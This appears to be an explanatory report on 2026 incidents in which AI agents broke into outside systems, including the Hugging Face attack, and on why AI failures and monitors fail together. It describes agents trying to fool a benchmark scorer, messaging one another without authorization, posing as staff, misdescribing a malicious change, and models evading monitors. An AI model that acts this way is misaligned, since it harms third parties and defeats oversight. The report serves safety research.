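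### Did reduced human supervision cause the incidents?

It is tempting to connect the two halves of this story. Developers removed people from the training of reasoning models, and soon afterward those models began breaking into other people's systems. But the explanations that investigators and developers have given point mostly to other things:

| Incident | Explanation offered |
|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | Unusual test conditions, a very persistent model, and interaction among agents |
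| Escape from a training run, September | A configuration error |
| Probing of Epoch AI's website, October | An impossible task, instructions never to give up, and internet access |
| Scripts for copying email, disclosed in November | Possibly training meant to help the model resist malicious instructions hidden in text |

The October case shows how much the task can matter. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* describes an experiment by Trajectory Labs, a research company. The company asked agents to get the official answers to problems that did not exist in Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and repeatedly told them never to stop. About 40 agents began investigating Epoch's live website, and some posed as members of staff. After Epoch gave them a way to make contact, the agents sent 487 messages and more than 36,000 requests in three hours. Trajectory Labs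 identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this. Running the same agents on a solvable task, or without the instruction never to stop, would help show how much each condition contributed.

Weak containment also matters. Based on tests it ran afterward, OpenAI believes the safeguards then on its public products would have prevented the July attack. The agents got as far as they did partly because the research systems lacked those safeguards. This is a failure to supervise models while they are running, which is different from a lack of human supervision in training. A company could train a model entirely on human demonstrations and still forget to isolate it.

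Reduced supervision in training could still have contributed. A verifier that checks only the result overlooks broken rules and rewards a model for continuing until something works, which may explain some of the persistence. But more human guidance may not always help. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that the email scripts came from training intended to make the model safer.

None of these investigations isolates reduced human supervision as a cause. To do so, researchers would have to train copies of one base model on the same tasks, with people reviewing the methods of some copies and a program checking only the results of others. They would then compare copies of equal ability, with the same tools and containment. The closest experiments in the previous section varied something else. Jose and Stastny compared vulnerable tests with patched ones, which isolates the effect of a loophole,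 but both kinds of test were equally automatic.

Results from OpenAI's models suggest that neither capability nor automated training alone determines whether a model will misbehave. In a simulation based on the July attack, OpenAI gave models the hardest hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, while the more capable Astra never did. OpenAI credits several changes for the improvement, including more careful and consistent grading during reinforcement learning. It also found that its models tended to lose track of instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember kept their behavior acceptable for longer. Both changes improved what the training rewarded, and OpenAI does not say that they required more human labels. Astra is also better than Sol at evading monitors when told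 to, so its perfect score in the simulation should be confirmed with tests that it is unlikely to recognize.

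## When do AI failures happen together?

About 700 agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nearly all were copies of the same OpenAI model. Failures are correlated when they share a cause and so occur together more often than independent failures would. Correlated failures matter for safety because many safeguards rely on one part of a system catching what another misses.

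### Three monitors with one blind spot

Suppose three monitors check everything an agent does, and an alarm from any one of them stops the agent. Each monitor misses 10% of violations. If their misses are independent, 0.1% of violations (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three.

Now suppose half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, such as commands in an unusual programming language. All three miss every violation in this blind spot, which covers 5% of violations. Their other misses rarely coincide and add only about 0.01%. All three monitors therefore miss the same violation about 5% of the time, fifty times as often as before.

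Testing each monitor separately would not reveal the problem, because each one misses 10% of violations in both cases. The developer would have to check how often the monitors miss the same violation. A violation that gets past one monitor has a 10% chance of getting past another if the misses are independent, but a 53% chance if the monitors share the blind spot. Adding more monitors with the same blind spot would still leave 5% of violations undetected.

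Training against the monitors increases the share of violations they miss. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 violations fall in the monitors' blind spot. If training penalizes what the monitors catch and eliminates 90% of the other 950, 95 of those remain, along with all 50 in the blind spot. The monitors now miss about a third of the remaining violations, up from 5%, even though the monitors haven't changed.

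### The monoculture argument

The worry about relying on one system is older than language models. Farmers who all plant the same crop can lose everything to one disease, and security researchers have made a similar argument about computers that all run the same software. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan applied the idea to decision-making in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), showing that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate than the methods it replaces and nothing unexpected happens.

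In a made-up example, two firms, in random order, each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is suitable. An algorithm ranks the suitable applicant first 60% of the time, second 15% and third 25%. Each firm's own reviewers rank that applicant first 50% of the time, second 20% and third 30%, and the two firms' reviewers make mistakes independently of each other.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two choices, which include the suitable applicant 75% of the time. If both use their own reviewers, the first firm hires the suitable applicant 50% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm picks the right one of the remaining two 60% of the time, so one of the firms hires the suitable applicant 80% of the time. The less accurate method is better for the two firms together because the second firm's reviewers can correct the first firm's mistake.

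Neither firm gains by switching back to its reviewers on its own, though. A firm has a 37.5% chance of hiring the suitable applicant when both use the algorithm, and a 37% chance if it switches back while the other doesn't. AI developers could face a similar choice if they all pick the same monitor because it is the most accurate on the market.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how far welfare can fall in one model of a hiring market, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there. It leaves open how harmful monoculture would be in other models. Worse hiring on average is also a different problem from several safeguards failing at once, which can be serious even if it is rare.

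### What AI systems have in common

Copies of one model have the most in common. Their answers vary because each copy picks tokens at random, but they all use the same probabilities. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of violations. If each run has a 10% chance of missing any given violation, running it three times would reduce the misses to 0.1%. But if every run misses the same 10%, repeating it won't help. Majority voting also fails when most copies make the same mistake, so training on the most common answer can reinforce that mistake.

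Models with different weights can still have a common origin. Developers often build several models from one base model, or fine-tune different models on the same samples, as DeepSeek did with samples from R1. Any systematic mistake in those samples could spread to every model trained on them.

Shared training environments are another possible link. If two developers bought the same faulty coding environment, both could reward the same incomplete solution, even if their models had nothing else in common.

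Self-play can remove all independent checks by making one model the proposer, the solver and the judge. Suppose the model has learned the false rule that dividing by one half halves a number. As the proposer, it sets the problem of 12 divided by one half and gives 6 as the answer. As the solver, it answers 6, and as the judge, it approves. The correct answer is 24, but the solver gets the full reward and training strengthens the false rule. A separate judge that misses 10% of mistakes would probably catch this one, unless it had learned the same rule.

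A model can still catch some of its own mistakes, such as a miscopied digit, because those vary from one attempt to the next. This may partly explain why self-checking worked on the Countdown puzzles. The Python interpreter in Absolute Zero may have faults too, but they don't come from the model's training.

### How often do models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this with two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face's collection covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers looked only at questions both got wrong, since two accurate models will agree on many right answers.

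When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

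The two collections differ in how strongly each factor is associated with models erring alike. On Helm, having the same developer was associated with only 2 extra percentage points of agreement, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy. On the Hugging Face questions, the same difference in accuracy was associated with about 5 extra points, less than having the same developer (6.6) or the same architecture (7.6).

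Faulty answer keys could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors. When the key is wrong, two models that give the right answer will be marked as making the same error. If 3% of the answers in a key are wrong, they could account for up to 20% of the errors of a model that scores 85%, but at most 7.5% of the errors of a model that scores 60%. The best models would then seem to share more mistakes even without a common weakness.

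In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found a similar trend with a different measure:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two models that are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options would agree about 65.3% of the time if their errors were independent. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its final choice.

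The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger in models tuned to follow instructions, and a preliminary analysis suggested that harder questions explained little of it.

They also tested whether a judge favors models that resemble it. Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers to questions in science, mathematics and other subjects, without seeing the correct answers. The correlation between a model's marks and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because models that resembled the judges more also tended to be more accurate. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

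For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Such errors arise, according to Kim and colleagues, when a judge gives the same wrong answer as the model it is marking and so counts that answer as correct. Their judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones, whose correct answers they sometimes marked as wrong.

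Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real résumés in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Shared errors may not explain all of those rejections, because 20 careful human reviewers would also tend to reject the same unsuitable applicants.

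Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, which can't show whether models would break the same rules or miss the same violations. All nine of Goel and colleagues' judge models came out in 2024, before reinforcement learning for reasoning became common. Newer models may share more mistakes if they learned from the same environments, or fewer if they check their work in different ways.

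### Can a trait spread through unrelated data?

Models from a common base may also pass traits to one another through training data that shows no visible sign of them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this "subliminal learning". They told a teacher model to be obsessed with something, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on those numbers, which contained no reference to cats. When asked for its favorite animal, the student sometimes chose cats.

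The effect depended largely on the two models having the same base. Nearly identical networks respond to training in similar ways, so imitating the teacher's numbers can also move the student towards the teacher's other habits. The same numbers mostly don't have this effect on a student with a different base.

If subliminal learning affects ordinary training, filtering a model's outputs for correctness would not stop an unwanted trait from passing to a model trained on them. DeepSeek's training of R1 met the conditions for subliminal learning, because the company fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on solutions from a model built on the same base. Checking those solutions could not have ruled out that R1 acquired a hidden trait, though this doesn't show that it did.

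Subliminal learning may be a narrower effect than it first appeared. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, subliminal learning should matter less to developers who retrain all of a model's weights. Researchers have found the effect in open Qwen and Gemma models and, reliably, in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily tell whether LoRA explains the GPT results.

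### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw. It started tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a Redwood Research researcher, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face between July 11 and 13.

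The agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already found a way to produce answers that the scorer would accept, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got those answers. Hundreds of them spent days trying to get around this check. OpenAI had not set one up, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed.

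That mistake shows two ways failures can become correlated. Most of the agents were copies of one model and had read the same paper, so many could have made the same mistake independently. They also repeated it to one another on the message board, where newcomers learned that the scorer was strict.

#### A common disposition

About 95% of the agents involved came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks gave many of the agents the same reason to cheat. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Per task, they came up about 47 times as often as the others.

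OpenAI found that the agents' training had also reinforced similar behavior. Agents had sometimes left messages for one another in shared systems during training, even without an official tool for doing so. In one of the training runs behind the research model, serious cases of unauthorized communication became more common, as did attempts to probe systems outside the task.

Some agents came up with the same ideas independently. One set up a personal mailbox on the message board, and nobody used it. About five hours later another agent did the same, apparently without having seen the first mailbox, and this time the idea spread. METR also noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense, perhaps because the sender and the reader were nearly the same model working on similar tasks.

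#### Communication

Participation in the attack rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to more than 90% after one agent posted a discovery and another confirmed it. Without the board, each of the other agents would have had to make that discovery itself, so a common disposition doesn't explain why so many chose the same target at the same time.

If 1,200 isolated agents each have a 1% chance of finding a way in, we should expect about 12 to succeed. If they can share what they find, one success is enough for all 1,200, and at least one agent will almost certainly succeed.

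The agents also organized one another. While it was active, one agent with an unusually large budget sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work traceable to it. Some agents were persuaded by others to run experiments for the group's benefit that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, which an isolated agent would have had no reason to do.

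Communication also sometimes led agents to hold back. One agent considered emailing a researcher to request access to a private dataset and asked the board for consent. Ethical objections stopped the plan. Another agent recognized the attack as malicious and refused to take part. But such cases were rare, and most agents that expressed doubts joined anyway.

METR used its analysis software to list the motives that 100 agents gave as they joined during the busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 cited information about the scorer or access to it, 25 cited a direct assignment or division of labor, and 21 cited helping other agents. This suggests that most agents had their own reason to join, although they knew about the opportunity because of the board. METR did not check these classifications in detail.

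To test the two explanations separately, researchers would need to run the same agents on the same impossible tasks with no way to communicate, then run a mixture of different models with a message board. If the isolated copies still attacked outside systems at a high rate, disposition would be the larger problem. If the mixed group cooperated just as readily, using different models would offer little protection if they could still communicate.

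#### The investigation had a similar weakness

The transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them, although some of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. In one case, an agent had described a malicious change misleadingly, and the analysis did not make the deception clear. When METR asked another analysis agent to review the case, it said the first analysis might have been too harsh.

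METR found no sign that Sol had deliberately lied, but says it could not rule this out. Its researchers tried to check the work by hand and found it difficult, because short excerpts made little sense without their context. The analysis agents also produced more than a thousand pages of their own. Without these agents, METR could not have completed the investigation in six days and would have had to do a much smaller one.

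### When is it better to have identical systems?

Identical systems also have an advantage, because a developer that finds a fault in one copy can fix or withdraw all of them. OpenAI says that by July 23, three days after it linked its models to the attack, it had shut down the research model's whole family. But it found another version still running and shut that down on July 29. A developer can withdraw only the copies it knows about and controls, which excludes models whose weights it has released.

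Withdrawing the model also doesn't undo what it has changed. On July 19, agents running a different internal model used material that the earlier agents had left in a shared system to regain administrator access, so the two failures were linked through that system rather than through the models' weights.

A single model is also easier to test than several different ones. If a model completes 10,000 independent test runs without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. If the same number of runs is split evenly among ten models and none fails, we can conclude only that each model's failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000.

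Whether variety helps also depends on how many failures it takes to cause harm. Suppose each model has a 1% chance of a serious hidden fault. With ten copies of one model, there is a 1% chance that all ten have the fault and a 99% chance that none do. With ten independently built models, the chance that all ten are faulty is negligible, but the chance that at least one is faulty rises to 9.6%.

Monitors should be as different as possible, because a violation gets through only if all of them miss it. For agents with access to dangerous systems, where one faulty agent could cause a disaster, it may be safer to run them all on one thoroughly tested model. But hundreds of agents failing together may be much harder to stop than one, especially if they can share what they learn.

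### Can developers make failures more independent?

The most obvious step is to use judges from different developers, as Mahmoud and colleagues did when they had three companies' models check a rubric. This alone may not help much, since in the Helm results models from different companies still chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Goel and colleagues warn that a panel of similar models could amplify their shared biases. But neither study tested whether a mixed panel catches more violations, and how often models choose the same wrong exam answer is only a rough guide to that.

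A weaker judge may be more useful than another strong one if it makes different mistakes. In the earlier example, adding a second monitor with the same blind spot reduces misses from 10% to about 5%. Adding a monitor that misses 20% of violations, but independently of the first, reduces them to 2%.

Goel and colleagues found some support for this when they trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The stronger model gained more when its mistakes were less similar to its weaker supervisor's, although this correlation weakened from −0.85 to −0.35 after the researchers adjusted for the difference in accuracy. They also looked at questions that the supervisor got right but the strong model got wrong even after training on true answers. When the strong model was trained on the supervisor's labels instead, it got 42% of these questions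 right, so it had evidently learned something new from the weaker model.

Using a different base model helps more clearly against subliminal learning, which mostly needs a common base. It helps less with mistakes that come from the same web pages, teacher model or purchased environments. Goel and colleagues suggest that even a very different architecture may not be enough. They also note that nobody has a reliable way to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable, so developers may have to choose between a more capable monitor and a more independent one.

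A related judge can still catch obvious violations. After the attack, OpenAI tried its automatic reviewer, another model that examines risky actions before they run, on some of the transcripts. In these preliminary tests, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI was testing its own product on an attack it already knew about, but the result suggests that the July agents didn't depend on a blind spot shared by every OpenAI model.

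People are likely to make different mistakes from models, so they are a valuable check, but there are far too few of them to read everything. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions, of which 1,000 are violations, and every monitor misses the same 50. If people read 1,000 randomly chosen actions that the monitors approved, they have only about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the 50. Spot checks can reveal a common problem but will often miss a rare one. The checks are also much less independent if a model chooses which cases people see or writes the summaries they read.

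People can use the same time more efficiently by planting known violations. With 1,000 planted violations, the blind spot in the example would let about 50 past all three monitors, which would be hard to overlook. But the test can miss a blind spot if the people who design it don't think to plant the kind of violation the monitors can't see.

Some safeguards, such as a rule that blocks all outside connections, don't depend on whether a model recognizes an action as wrong. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls to prevent an attack, several to detect it and several to limit the damage. But even controls that don't judge behavior can share a weakness. Before July, many of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents used the same internal service to install software, and that service also let them exchange messages and reach the internet.
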